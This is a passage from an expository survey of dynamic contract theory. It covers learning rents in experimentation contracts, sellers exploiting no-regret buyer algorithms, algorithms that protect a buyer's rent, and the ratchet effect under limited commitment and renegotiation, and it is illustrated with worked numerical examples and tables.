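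The temptation is greater here than in the first example, because the 3 per round is now the investor's money. In the second round, the agent will pocket the 3 unless he expects to earn at least that much from success, so the bonus is again 20. In the first round he must expect to earn 4.6, which takes a bonus of 23. Of this 4.6, 3 matches the money he could pocket now. Another 0.6 compensates him for the 0.2 probability that success costs him the 3 he would expect from a second round. The last 1 matches what he would gain from knowing, after pocketing the money, that the failure was not evidence against the project. Bergemann and Hege call this gain the learning rent.

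In every round, the investor has to recover what she spends, and the agent has to expect to receive at least the same amount. Funding therefore stops when the project is still twice as likely to be good as at the efficient stopping point. In the example, a second round is efficient if a success is worth at least 20, but the investor will pay for it only if a success is worth at least 40.

Bergemann and Hege find that being able to watch how the entrepreneur spends the money leaves the investor worse off, at least when she cannot prove in court what she has seen. If she sees him pocket the money, both know that the project is as promising as before. She then has every reason to fund it again next period, and he can pocket the money again. She can protect herself only by releasing the money more slowly.

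If the principal cannot observe the agent's effort, every failure makes her more pessimistic about the project, whether or not he tried. He knows that after enough failures she will stop funding it. Her pessimism therefore commits her to stopping, which reduces what he gains by stalling. She has to pay the learning rent, but Bergemann and Hege prove that the reduced gain from stalling has the larger effect. Whatever the two currently believe about the project, she funds it at least as fast as she would if she could observe his effort.

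The difference can be large. Suppose good projects succeed at a rate of 40 per cent a year, a success is worth four times the average cost of achieving one with a good project, and both players discount the future at 10 per cent a year. An investor who cannot watch the agent then funds the project at half the efficient rate until she stops. An investor who can watch the agent never funds it faster than that, and her funding slows towards zero as failures accumulate.

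This result does not mean that investors should generally choose not to watch. It relies on the project having no deadline, because with a short one the agent could not stall for long anyway. It also assumes, without explanation, that an investor who has chosen not to watch cannot start later.

In Hörner and Samuelson (2013), *Incentives for experimenting agents*, the principal again provides the funds. The more the agent expects to earn after a failure, the more she must pay him to try now, so she wants to lower those expected earnings. In the first example, when a success is worth 25, ruling out the second round raises her profit from 1.6 to 2. In the paper's efficient equilibria, the agent works as much as possible for an initial period, and then the two switch to the worst continuation that is still an equilibrium.

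### Charging for information in advance

The researcher's rent of 1 would disappear if the principal could charge him 1 when he signs. The two bonuses of 20 would still make him work in both rounds, and he would expect to end up with zero.

The same idea applies to anything the agent learns after signing. Take the buyer from the earlier example, whose valuation v is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. If he knows v before they deal, the seller charges 2, and a buyer with v = 3 earns 1. If he will learn v only after signing, she can charge him 2 in advance for the right to take the goods without further payment. The goods are worth 2 to him on average, so he expects to gain nothing, even though he will learn v privately. He ends up 1 ahead if v is 3 and 1 behind if v is 1.

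Eső and Szentes (2017), in *Dynamic contracting*, prove a general version of this, which they call an irrelevance theorem. They trace the insight to Baron and Besanko's 1984 work on regulating a monopoly over time. An agent usually knows something when he signs, and what he learns later may be related to it. A buyer who likes a product today, for example, will probably like it next month. Eső and Szentes therefore separate the new information from the old by ranking the later valuation among those that were possible. If it is higher than 70 per cent of them, the new information is the number 70. This rank is equally likely to take any value whatever the buyer knew before, so his earlier knowledge does not help him predict it.

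Now compare two principals, one who can observe these later ranks and one who has to rely on the agent's reports. Either of them has to deter an agent who lies about what he knows at signing and is honest about everything he learns afterwards. Ruling out that one lie determines how much more an agent with better initial information must earn, and the answer is the same in both cases. For any plan that both principals can carry out, the agent's rent is therefore the same, and it is a reward only for what he knew when he signed. (An agent whose preferences never change learns nothing new, so his whole rent is of this kind.)

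The theorem does not make later information harmless. A principal who can observe it can carry out some plans that the other cannot, because the agent would misreport. The theorem also has several conditions:

- The principal must keep her promises. Once the seller has collected 2 in advance, she would like to charge for the goods as well, and a buyer who expects this will not pay the 2.
- The agent must be free to refuse only at the start. If a buyer who finds that v is 1 can cancel and get his money back, the seller loses her payment from exactly the buyers she overcharged.
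- Both the fee and the later gains must count equally for him. A buyer who worries about ending up 1 behind will not pay the full 2.
- His possible types must form a continuous range. Eső and Szentes cite a result by Krähmer and Strausz that the theorem can fail when there are only a few separate types.

Hidden effort is not on this list because the theorem already allows for it. One application is to an investment adviser whose skill changes over time and whose effort the client cannot see. His rent still depends only on his skill when he signs the contract.

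The researcher keeps his rent because he cannot pay an up-front fee. Bergemann and Hege's entrepreneur has no money either, and his investor can't commit. Hidden effort also matters because it forces the principal to pay for success. If she could see the researcher work, she could pay him 3 for each attempt and owe him no rent, even if he had no money. Because she must use bonuses instead, and he can make those bonuses more valuable by shirking, she has to pay him extra to keep him working. An up-front fee would let her recover that extra pay.

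The claim that learning creates a rent of its own is too strong. It holds when the agent cannot pay up front or when the principal cannot commit to future terms. Both conditions apply to the clinic in the repeated game, which never charges patients to join and revises its offers as it learns. The clinic may therefore have to pay for what a patient discovers about his own side effects, but he can't profit by pretending to have tried the drug, because the clinic can count his pills.

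### When the agent knows his own ability

In *Optimal Contracts for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) give the principal the advantages that the investor lacked. She commits to a contract at the start, and the agent can pay her any amount. Neither she nor the agent knows whether the project is good, and she can't observe his effort. The agent knows whether his ability is high or low, but the principal knows only the probability of each.

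If the principal knew the agent's ability, she could sell him the project for its full expected value and let him keep the proceeds. He would then work for as long as was efficient, and she would get the entire surplus. If she could see his effort but knew nothing about his ability, she could also get the entire surplus by paying him his cost for each attempt. He earns a rent only if both his ability and his effort are hidden.

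Suppose the researcher in the first example is the low type, and there is also a high type, who succeeds with probability 0.6 if the idea is good. The two types are equally likely, and a success is worth 25. Two attempts are then efficient for either type. If the principal offers the low type two attempts with a bonus of 20 and a fee of 1, his expected payoff is zero. A high type who takes this contract earns the bonus with probability 0.42 instead of 0.32, and expects 2.3 after his costs and the fee. The principal therefore has to give him that much in his own contract.

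If the principal lets the low type make only one attempt, with a bonus of 15 and no fee, a high type who poses as a low type earns only 1.5.

| | High type: attempts, rent | Low type: attempts, rent | Principal's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows his ability | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 4.00 |
| She does not, and both get two attempts | 2, 2.3 | 2, 0 | 2.85 |
| She does not, and the low type gets one | 2, 1.5 | 1, 0 | 2.95 |

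The principal chooses the last row. As with the high-cost supplier, she makes the low type's contract less efficient so that it is less attractive to the high type. Halac and colleagues prove that the high type always works for the efficient length of time, while the low type never works longer than is efficient and usually stops too early. To deter the low type from taking the high type's contract, the principal makes that contract riskier by raising both the up-front fee and the bonus for success. In the example, the high type could pay 3.9 up front and receive 25 for a success, and a low type who signed that contract would expect to lose 1.3.

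A better pool of researchers can therefore produce fewer successes. In the example, if high types make up 40 per cent of the pool, the principal gives low types two attempts, and the average chance of success is 36 per cent. If high types make up 50 per cent, she gives low types only one attempt, and the average chance falls to 31 per cent.

It can be efficient for a more able agent to make fewer attempts. If a success is worth 30, the low type should try three times and the high type twice. The high type is more likely to succeed with a good idea, so his failures are stronger evidence that the idea is bad. This makes the general problem much harder, because a high type who takes the low type's contract may not want to work for as long as it allows. When the high type should stop no later than the low type, Halac and colleagues can find the best contracts only for players who do not discount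 the future.

With discounting, the low type's bonus rises over time. If a payment one round later is worth 10 per cent less, a low type with two attempts is offered a bonus of 19.5 in the first round and 20 in the second. A shirker has to wait for his gain, so it takes slightly less to make him work in the first round. Halac and colleagues compare such contracts to contract farming, in which a company sells a farmer seed and agrees to buy back the crop at set prices. They suggest that field experiments could test whether rewards that rise over time keep farmers trying a new crop for longer.

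Here learning causes the distortion but not the rent. Suppose everyone knows the project is good, and the principal sets a distant deadline. Each attempt is then as valuable as the first, and an agent who has failed many times is almost certainly a low type. Shortening the low type's contract would lose a lot of surplus and save little rent, so the principal either excludes him or lets him continue until the deadline. The high type's rent comes from his ability, which he knew when he signed, and this is consistent with the irrelevance theorem.

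That changes if payments to the agent can never be negative. Halac and colleagues show that both types then earn a rent, as long as the principal lets both of them try. Their result assumes that the players do not discount the future and that the high type should work longer than the low type. The low type's rent is the one from the first example, which the principal had to pay because the agent could shirk in secret.

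### When work continues after a failure

*Rewarding success and failure* (Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov, 2026) studies an agent who first runs experiments to find out whether production will be cheap, and then produces regardless of the result. He cannot lose money on average under his own contract, so if the experiments fail, the principal must pay him at least what she expects production to cost.

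This gives a shirker a second way to gain. The two-round research example shows how if a good idea makes production cheap and a bad one adds 10 to the cost. If the researcher runs both experiments and both fail, the probability that production is cheap is 0.26. If he skips the second after the first fails, he still puts that probability at 0.375, so he expects production to cost 1.1 less than the principal pays him for it. To make him work, she has to raise the bonus for success from 20 to about 27.

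The agent also has private information at the start. A high type thinks low-cost production is more likely than a low type does. If hidden effort is the main problem, the bonuses that make each type work are large enough that the agent also reports his type truthfully. Both types then stop experimenting too early, and the principal rewards only success.

If the experiments are very accurate and the types are hard to tell apart, the principal may reward the low type for failing. Suppose that an experiment detects cheap production nine times in ten, and that the high type initially puts the probability of cheap production at 0.6 and the low type at 0.4. One failure lowers an honest high type's estimate to 0.13. A low type can claim to be a high type, skip the experiment and keep his estimate of 0.4. With the same cost difference of 10, the principal would overpay him by 2.7 for production.

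The principal has to offer the low type something to stop him from doing this, but whatever she offers may also attract the high type. A high type posing as a low type would receive a reward for success with probability 0.54, and an honest low type would receive it with probability only 0.36. A reward for failure would go to the high type with probability 0.46 and to the low type with probability 0.64, so it favours the low type, whom she wants to pay. But it also makes shirking more attractive, so she has to raise the reward for success to compensate.

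In the same case, the principal may ask the low type to run more experiments than is efficient. A high type who poses as a low type gains because she overestimates his production costs. Without experiments, their estimates differ by 0.2, which is worth 2 to him. After one failure the gap is worth about 0.7, and after two only about 0.1, so extra experiments reduce his rent. This effect cannot occur in the model of Halac and colleagues, where nobody produces after a failure. It doesn't require hidden effort, however. Khalil, Lawarrée and Rodivilov (2019) had already found it in *Learning from failures*, using a model where the agent's private information was the only problem.

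The high type, by contrast, runs too few experiments. The more failures the principal expects from him, the more pessimistic she becomes, and the more a low type can gain by claiming to be a high type and shirking.

The principal could avoid the second gain from shirking by hiring one agent to experiment and another to produce. Khalil and colleagues find that this is best when hidden effort is the main problem, and give the example of drug companies that pay outside firms to run clinical trials. When private information is the main problem, she does better with a single agent, because she already owes him a rent for being honest about his type and can also make him work by choosing when to pay it. Khalil and colleagues suggest this is why the surgeon who evaluates a patient usually performs the operation too.

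## The view that a learning agent loses his rent

An agent who prefers whatever has paid best so far is predictable. A principal can make one option pay well for a while and then worsen its terms, and the agent will stay with it until its record falls below that of the alternatives. In some models she can take the whole surplus this way. She only needs to know what kind of algorithm he uses.

### Free now, expensive later

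An example in *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* is easiest to follow with three buyers, who value an item at ¼, ½ and 1. One buyer arrives each round, and the seller cannot tell which. The buyer with value ¼ comes half the time, and the other two come a quarter of the time each. If the seller always charged the same price, she could earn at most 300 over 1,200 rounds.

The buyers use mean-based algorithms, which keep a running total of what each option has earned, or would have earned, and almost never pick an option whose total is well below the best one. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based.

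Suppose the seller gives the item away for 600 rounds and then charges 1. The buyer with v = ½ gains ½ in each free round and loses ½ in each later one, so his total from buying stays above zero until the end. The buyer with v = ¼ loses ¾ in each later round and stops buying after round 800.

| Buyer's valuation | Visits | Gain from free items | Gain from later purchases | Seller's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
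| ¼ | 600 | 75 | −75 | 100 |
| ½ | 300 | 75 | −75 | 150 |
| 1 | 300 | 150 | 0 | 150 |

The seller earns 400 instead of 300, and two of the buyers end up with nothing. By adding more possible bids and timing the good and bad periods for each, she can get every buyer to buy in every round and leave them all with almost nothing. Her revenue then approaches 600, the full value of the items. The same auction works whatever the valuations are, so she doesn't need to know anything about them.

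The buyer sees only his own record and cannot tell whether the high prices are permanent or a passing anomaly, so he keeps paying 1 for something worth ½, even though this looks foolish.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions in which several mean-based buyers compete for each item. This is harder because a seller who wants to extract the full value must always sell to the buyer who values the item most, even while she lures the others.

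Buyers can partly protect themselves by never bidding more than the item is worth to them, but the seller can still gain by lowering her price over time. Suppose a bid of ½ always wins the item and costs ½, while a bid of ¼ wins nothing for 400 rounds and after that wins the item for ¼. The buyer with v = ½ switches to the lower bid as soon as it starts winning. The buyer with v = 1 has by then gained so much from bidding ½ that the lower bid's total gain doesn't catch up until the last round, so he pays ½ every time. The seller earns 350 in this example.

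### Paying a share, then nothing

In *Contracting with a Learning Agent*, Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues (2024) consider these auctions impractical and instead study contracts in which the principal cannot see the agent's effort and pays him a share α of whatever a project brings in. They find that her best plan is simple. In their example, success is worth 1, and the agent can do nothing, make a moderate effort that costs him 1/6 and succeeds half the time, or work hard at a cost of 1/2 and always succeed.

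The agent needs a share of 1/3 to prefer moderate effort to none, and 2/3 to prefer hard work to moderate effort. Either fixed share leaves the principal with 1/3 per round, for a total of 400 over 1,200 rounds.

Suppose the principal offers slightly more than 2/3 for 600 rounds and then nothing. At first the agent works hard and earns about 1/6 a round, so after 600 rounds he has 100 and she has 200. Moderate effort would have earned him about 100 as well. Once the payments stop, the total he would have earned from hard work falls by 1/2 a round, while the total for moderate effort falls by only 1/6, so he switches to moderate effort. He continues until round 1,200, when the total for moderate effort reaches zero, which is what he would have earned by doing nothing. By then he has lost the 100 he earned, and the principal has collected another 300, for a total of 500.

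Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that if the principal chooses the best initial share and the best time to stop paying, no other sequence of shares guarantees her more against a mean-based agent. The result also covers projects with many outcomes if she can only scale all her payments up or down together. If she can change each payment separately, she can sometimes do slightly better. In one example with four outcomes, she earns at least 0.764 a round, while the best free-fall contract earns her at most 0.753.

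### How both sides can gain

In effect, the agent responds to the average of all the shares offered so far. In the example, this average is 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and then falls, reaching 1/3 in round 1,200. Whenever he switches actions, the old and new actions have the same total payoff so far, so he ends up earning what he would have earned under a fixed share equal to the final average, which is zero here. But the final average can be higher than the best fixed share, and then both players gain. The numbers below are illustrative.

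| Effort | Brings in | Costs the agent | Share he needs | Principal keeps at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 | 1 | 10% | 9 |
| Medium | 20 | 7 | 60% | 8 |
| High | 40 | 23 | 80% | 8 |

The best fixed share for the principal is 10 per cent, which earns her 9 a round, while the agent nets nothing. Suppose she instead offers him just over 80 per cent for the first 750 rounds and nothing for the last 250. While she pays him, he makes a high effort and nets 9 a round. After she stops, he makes a medium effort and loses 7 a round. Over the 1,000 rounds, she averages 11 a round and he averages 5. If they continued without pay, he would soon drop to low effort, and her average would fall because she would earn only 10 a round.

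High effort creates much more surplus than low effort, but under a fixed share the principal would have to give the agent most of it. The unpaid rounds let her recover enough to make high effort worth inducing. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that in a family of projects with n actions, total surplus rises by a factor of order n and the agent's payoff by a factor of order log n.

The plan depends on knowing when the relationship will end. In the first example, the principal gains nothing over a fixed share if the relationship ends after 600 rounds. If it lasts beyond round 1,500 and she never resumes paying, she does worse than with a fixed share. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that for any percentage advantage over the best fixed share, a wide enough range of possible end dates prevents her from guaranteeing it. Her advantage comes from letting the average share fall, which cannot continue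 indefinitely.

### Swap regret

The agent in the first example has no regret of the usual kind. Doing nothing throughout would have earned him zero, moderate effort throughout about zero, and hard work throughout would have lost him 200. Yet he lost 100 by working without pay in the last 600 rounds. He would have kept that 100 if he had done nothing every time he chose moderate effort.

This shortfall is his swap regret, the amount he could have gained by replacing each action he took with some other action in every round in which he took it. A no-swap-regret algorithm brings the average shortfall towards zero, so an agent who used one would stop working soon after the payments stopped. In the second example, the principal would then have no reason to offer 80 per cent, so she would offer 10, and he would earn nothing instead of 5.

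Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, compare no-regret and no-swap-regret agents across a wide class of problems. Their benchmark, U*, is what the principal would earn if she announced her strategy first and the agent responded perfectly. Against any no-regret agent, she can earn an average of at least U* minus a term of order √(R/T), where R is the agent's total regret and T is the number of rounds. Against a no-swap-regret agent, her average can't exceed U* plus a term of order S/T, where S is his total swap regret. If R and S are both 1,000 after a million rounds, these terms are about 0.03 and 0.001, ignoring constants. The first is larger because a mistake that barely lowers the agent's payoff can greatly reduce the principal's.

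If the agent's swap regret is small, then in the rounds where he took a given action, that action was nearly the best response to the principal's average offer in those rounds. She could therefore have earned about as much by committing to draw one of these average offers at random and recommending the matching action. Since U* is the most she can earn by committing, small swap regret prevents her from earning much more than U*.

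The limit holds only if the agent has no private information. In the auction with bids of ½ and ¼, all three buyers have zero swap regret, yet the seller earns 350 instead of 300. The buyer with v = 1 would have gained nothing by always bidding ¼, because he would have missed the items sold in the first 400 rounds. But he would have gained by copying the buyer with v = ½, who won an item on every visit and paid only 1/3 on average. Swap regret does not include that gain, because the other buyer changed his bid partway through.

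*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* proposes an algorithm that closes this gap. A buyer who uses it also has no regret about not playing as a buyer with a lower valuation would have. He is like the supplier who was content with the contract meant for his own type, and the seller can earn no more than the best fixed price would bring.

That protection depends on the seller being unable to tell the buyers apart. If she deals with one buyer whose valuation v never changes, she can learn v and then earn v in every round. U* is then the whole surplus, so a rule that limits her to U* leaves him with nothing.

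### A buyer who does not know whether the seller adapts

Okumura studies this case. The buyer knows v, but in each round he has to choose an action, such as a bid, before he sees its terms. The seller decides whether each action wins the good and what it costs. The buyer sees only the outcome of the action he took. He can always opt out, in which case he wins nothing and pays nothing.

An online advertiser, for example, may know how much an advert view is worth to it but not how much different bids will cost. The advertiser also can't easily tell whether the platform is using past bids to set new prices. Okumura cites research showing that Yahoo raised its minimum price to 10 cents a click in 2003 and still had that minimum in 2008. Other research suggests that Amazon set prices for spare computing capacity differently from how it publicly described.

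The buyer commits to a learning algorithm before trade starts. The seller knows the algorithm and has prior beliefs about v. The buyer does not know her beliefs, or whether her policy is stationary (the terms in each round come from one fixed distribution) or adapts to his choices. Okumura calls an algorithm consistent if its average payoff against any stationary policy approaches that of the best action against that policy. The problem is to find a consistent algorithm that also protects the buyer's rent if the seller adapts.

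In the earlier example, the buyer's v is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. The best one-shot price is 2, which brings in 4/3 on average. The buyer's static screening rent is 1 if v = 3 and zero otherwise.

### Why standard algorithms fail

An adaptive seller can take the full surplus from a buyer who uses any no-regret algorithm. She first tests the buyer by charging 2.5 for a while and then 1.5. A buyer with v = 3 mostly buys at 2.5, one with v = 2 mostly waits for 1.5, and one with v = 1 mostly refuses both. She then charges slightly less than v for the remaining rounds, and the algorithm keeps buying because each purchase still yields a small gain. If the tests are short relative to the whole game, her average revenue approaches 2.

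A buyer who uses the algorithm cannot hide his value v by refusing to buy. Suppose the algorithm keeps his regret below 1,000 over a million rounds. If v = 3, each refusal at a price of 2.5 costs him 0.5, so he can refuse at most 2,000 times on average, and a test of 20,000 rounds will very probably reveal v. A forward-looking buyer might refuse more often to bring the price down, but regret does not count that benefit, because it compares his payoff with what another action would have earned at the prices the seller actually charged.

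The order of the tests matters too. If the seller started with a price of 1.5, a buyer with v = 2 could gain from buying at that price, use the gain to offset his loss from buying at 2.5, and still have no regret. The seller would then mistake him for a buyer with v = 3.

A buyer who follows an upper-confidence-bound rule, the kind that Scheid and colleagues use for the principal, reveals v through exploration. He occasionally tries actions that look worse than the best one, and he does so less often when the gap is large. The seller starts by giving the good away for about √T rounds. In a long enough game, the number of times the buyer opts out during these rounds is proportional to 1/v², so a buyer with v = 1 opts out nine times as often as one with v = 3. The seller can infer v from this count and then charge just below v.

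A buyer who uses uniform exploration tries every action equally often and from then on always takes the one that did best. The seller learns nothing about v from his exploration, but she doesn't need to know it. She gives the good away while he explores, so buying does best, and then charges the highest price she can. If that price is 4, he pays 4 in every remaining round, even if v is 1.

A buyer who uses successive elimination falls into the same trap. He permanently discards any action that looks clearly worse than another. While the good is free, he soon discards every action except buying, including opting out. Under either rule he loses more than his rent, because his payoff ends up far below M, the payoff of zero he could have had by never trading.

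### A buyer who can walk away

Okumura solves the problem by combining exploration that reveals nothing with a threat to leave. The simpler version works as follows.

1. The buyer tries every action about T^(2/3)(log T)^(1/3) times, in an order that does not depend on v.
2. For each action, he records how often he received the good and how much he paid on average. This record is his menu.
3. He works out which action would be best for him if the terms on the menu continued, and he repeats that action.
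4. After each round, he compares the terms he has received since then with the menu. If deliveries or payments have moved further than chance would explain, he opts out for good.

During the first step, the seller learns nothing about v, so she has to show every type the same menu, and each type chooses the option that suits him best. She is in the same position as a seller making a one-shot offer, so she cannot average more than 4/3 in the long run. If she worsens the terms by more than the tests allow, the buyer leaves and she loses all future revenue. Her best response is therefore to offer a price close to 2 from the start and keep to it, which gives a buyer with v = 3 a rent of about 1 per round.

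In general, as long as the seller maximises revenue, every type of buyer keeps at least his static screening rent in the long run, whatever she believes. A seller who preferred to hurt him could refuse to sell, but his long-run average payoff would still not fall below zero.

The buyer learns slowly in this version. Against a stationary policy, his average regret falls roughly like T^(−1/3), so he needs about eight times as many rounds to halve it. In a second version, he tries each action only about √T times before recording the menu, then gradually discards the worse actions while continuing to test the terms. His average regret then falls roughly like T^(−1/2), the fastest rate any algorithm can achieve, so in the limit the protection does not slow his learning.

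In games of realistic length, though, faster learning weakens the protection. The second version's menu is based on fewer observations, so its tests have to allow for more chance variation. The table shows how far the average payment could rise above the menu by the end of the game without making the buyer leave. It uses the formulas for the two tests, with valuations up to 3 and a maximum price of 4.

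| Version | Tries per action in a million rounds | Tolerated rise, a million rounds | Tolerated rise, a trillion rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 24,000 | 0.28 | 0.003 |
| Fast | 1,000 | 1.20 | 0.05 |

After a million rounds, the fast version would still allow a rise of 1.2, which is more than the rent of 1 that it should protect.

An honest change in the market can also set off the tests, just as exploitation can. A stationary policy almost never does, but a seller who raised her price because her costs had gone up would lose the buyer forever. The threat also works only if the buyer really stays away. A seller who expected a company to restart its algorithm after the algorithm had quit would have less reason to keep her terms.

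### Why no consistent rule can promise more

In the example, a buyer with v = 2 gets no protection because his static screening rent is zero. Okumura proves that no consistent algorithm can raise the guarantee for one combination of valuation and seller's beliefs without lowering it for another, so any consistent algorithm that protected this buyer would have a lower guarantee for some other combination.

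The first part of the proof limits the seller's revenue. Suppose the seller in the example could earn 1.5 instead of 4/3 against an algorithm that guarantees at least the static screening rent for all valuations and beliefs. In a second population, slightly more than half the buyers have v = 1 and the rest are split equally between 2 and 3, so the best one-shot price is 1. Buyers with v = 2 and v = 3 must therefore keep at least 1 and 2, so no buyer pays more than 1 on average. But nearly three quarters of this population has the same mix of valuations as the original one. The strategy that earned 1.5 before would earn at least 1.5 times that fraction, or about 1.12, which contradicts the limit of 1.

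The second part shows that she can always reach 4/3 by charging slightly less than 2 in every round. Because this policy is stationary, a consistent algorithm learns to buy if v is 2 or 3 and to opt out if v is 1. She cannot do better, so a revenue-maximising seller may use this policy. A buyer with v = 3 then keeps about 1 and a buyer with v = 2 keeps almost nothing, so no algorithm with this property can guarantee them more.

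The remedy therefore gives the buyer only what he would have kept if the two had traded once. In the earlier comparison of baselines, a buyer who also had v = 3 earned 1.5 a day by acting as if his valuation were lower. That required some idea of how the seller would respond, which the buyer here lacks.

### When the buyer is still learning his valuation

The same guarantees hold for a buyer who does not know v at first. In this version, the value of the good varies randomly from round to round around a fixed mean, and the buyer learns it only when he receives the good. The seller does not know the mean either. The buyer works out which action on the menu is best by comparing the average payoffs the actions have given him, instead of using v. He tests deliveries and payments as before.

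The seller can't mislead him by delivering the good only when it happens to be worth a lot to him, because she never sees what it is worth to him. She can prevent him from learning v by withholding the good, but his record of each action's payoff under her terms is still right on average.

Okumura proves that the buyer keeps at least the static screening rent for his mean valuation, so in the long run his initial ignorance costs him nothing. But a buyer who uses a no-regret algorithm again loses all his rent, because the seller can infer his mean valuation from his purchases.

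The result also supports the view that learning can create a rent. If the mean is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3, the guarantee is worth 1/3 a round on average to a buyer who started with no private information. The seller cannot recover this with an up-front fee, because her charge in any one round is limited and he can opt out of the other rounds.

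## Whether the principal can bind herself

Okumura's buyer protects his rent by committing to an algorithm before trade starts. Commitment can be just as valuable to a principal, because it removes the ratchet effect, the agent's incentive to hide how little he would accept. The name comes from central planning. Weitzman (1980) noted in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* that planners almost everywhere based a factory's next target partly on its current output. Private firms have the same problem. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, mention garment workers at Levi's who hid inventory to avoid looking too productive.

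### Buying twice from the same supplier

Suppose the principal buys in two equally weighted rounds from the supplier whose unit cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability. If she can commit, she can offer the one-shot menu of 8 units for 24 or 4 units for 16 in both rounds. The low-cost supplier then earns 8 a round, and the principal averages 20 a round, or 40 in total.

Without commitment, that menu no longer separates the types, because a low-cost supplier earns 8 today from either contract but loses his future rent if he takes the 8-unit contract. If he takes the 4-unit contract, the principal concludes that his cost is 4 per unit and next offers him 24 for 6 units, which earns him another 12.

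To separate the types in the first round, she has to pay the low-cost supplier that 12 in advance. If she keeps the quantities at 8 and 4, he needs a profit of 8 + 12 = 20, so she must pay him 36 for the 8 units. But a high-cost supplier can make 8 units for 32, so he can accept the 36, keep a profit of 4 and refuse to deal in the second round. Ekmekci, Maestri and Wei (2024), in *Turning the Ratchet*, call this "take-the-money-and-run".

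She can deter him by asking for more units, since each one costs him more than it costs a low-cost supplier. Let q_L and q_H be the first-round quantities, and let P be the payment for q_L. The high-cost supplier receives 4q_H, which just covers his cost. The low-cost supplier reveals himself if

P − 2q_L ≥ 2q_H + 12,

and the high-cost supplier leaves the generous contract alone if P ≤ 4q_L. Both conditions can hold only if q_L is at least q_H + 6. Her best choice is to buy 9 units for 36 from the low-cost supplier and 3 units for 12 from the other. She averages 13.5 in the first round and 25 in the second, when she knows his cost, for a total of 38.5.

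She could also learn nothing in the first round by buying 6 units for 24 from either type. That earns her 18, and the one-shot menu then earns her 20, for a total of 38. Separation is slightly better here, but a longer future makes early separation much more expensive. With three rounds, she would have to pay 24 in advance to separate the types in the first round, and her total would be at most 50. If she waited until the second round to separate them, she would earn 56.5.

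### What happens without commitment

In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983; journal version 1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole study a planner and a firm whose productivity is either high or low. The planner pays the firm a lump sum plus a bonus per unit and can change both in the second of two periods. The outcome depends on how much a productive firm loses in the first period by producing as little as an unproductive one.

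In the supplier example, the low-cost supplier's second-round rent is 8 if the principal has learned nothing and 12 if she is convinced that his cost is high. He always hides if hiding costs him less than 8 today, always reveals himself if it costs more than 12, and randomises in between. If hiding costs him 10, he reveals himself half the time, which leaves her just suspicious enough of a supplier who hides that he can expect a rent of 10.

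When a larger bonus makes hiding more expensive, as it usually does, Freixas and colleagues find that the planner sets the first-period bonus at or above its one-shot level. She may even exclude an unproductive firm in the first period that she would have kept in a one-shot deal. With a single bonus rate, an unproductive firm has no reason to take the money and run. For more flexible contracts, however, the 1983 report checks only whether the productive firm wants to hide. In the supplier example, that check would miss the high-cost supplier who accepts the 36 and leaves.

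In Laffont and Tirole's model, a firm's efficiency can take any value in a range. A regulator reimburses the firm's costs and pays it a bonus that depends on them, but she cannot observe its effort. The firm can quit after the first of two periods. Laffont and Tirole prove that no first-period scheme can induce every type of firm to reveal its efficiency.

To see why, suppose such a scheme existed and a firm pretended to be less efficient than it is by a tiny amount d. The pretence would earn it a rent of about d in the second period, worth γd today, where γ is the discount factor. The scheme must therefore make the pretence cost at least γd in the first period. A firm that pretends to be more efficient by d can quit before the second period, so the scheme must ensure that it gains nothing in the first. But for very small changes, a firm gains by moving in one direction what it loses by moving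 in the other, so the same amount would have to be both at least γd and at most zero, which is impossible.

The supplier example has a similar problem when there are many types. The required gap of 6 units does not shrink as the two costs get closer together. With ten possible costs spread between 2 and 4, the lowest-cost supplier would have to make at least 54 units in the first round, but the firm can use at most 10.

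Laffont and Tirole show that if the range of efficiencies is narrow, the regulator can either give almost every firm the same cost target or use a scheme under which the firm's choice switches back and forth infinitely often as its efficiency rises. If the contract were one-shot and her beliefs met a standard condition, she would separate all the types.

### Contracts that both sides can reopen

*Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) compares a series of short contracts with a renegotiable long-term contract between a seller and a buyer whose valuation is private. With short contracts, the price stays at the lowest possible valuation until the last few rounds, according to the summary in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibria in Repeated Sales* (Devanur, Peres and Sivan, 2014). If the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the seller charges 1 for nearly all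 of a long relationship, although she would average 1.5 a round if she could commit to a price of 3.

A long-term contract helps the principal, but less than full commitment would, because both sides may later want to change it. If the supplier chose the 4-unit contract in the first round, the repeated one-shot menu requires 4 units again in the second. By then both know that his cost is 4, and raising the quantity to 6 would add 2 to the surplus. She can offer him slightly more than 24 for 6 units, and he will agree. But a low-cost supplier who expects this can earn 12 instead of 8 in the second round by posing as a high-cost one, so she has to pay him 4 more to reveal his low cost.

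*Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* describes the same conflict in a contract between an insurer and a firm. Once the firm's choice has revealed its type, a new contract can benefit both, but if the firm expects one, it has less incentive to make that choice honestly.

| What the principal can promise | First-round units, low-cost and high-cost | Second-round units, low-cost and high-cost | Low-cost supplier's total profit | Her average total |
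|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rounds, with no changes | 8, 4 | 8, 4 | 16 | 40 |
| Both rounds, unless both agree to a change | 8, 4 | 8, 6 | 20 | 39 |
| The current round only, and she separates the types | 9, 3 | 8, 6 | 18 | 38.5 |
| The current round only, and she waits | 6, 6 | 8, 4 | 20 | 38 |

The high-cost supplier earns no rent in any of these cases. The low-cost supplier earns the least when the principal can commit fully. A renegotiable contract is better for the principal than a series of short ones because it can spread the low-cost supplier's rent over both rounds, so a high-cost supplier can't take a large first payment and then leave.

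Liang's lecture note on Hart and Tirole's model, *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics*, gives the same ranking for the seller's profit. Liang adds that a seller who rents to anonymous buyers earns the full-commitment profit even without commitment, because she cannot use a buyer's past choices against him.

### Why a committed principal ignores what she learns

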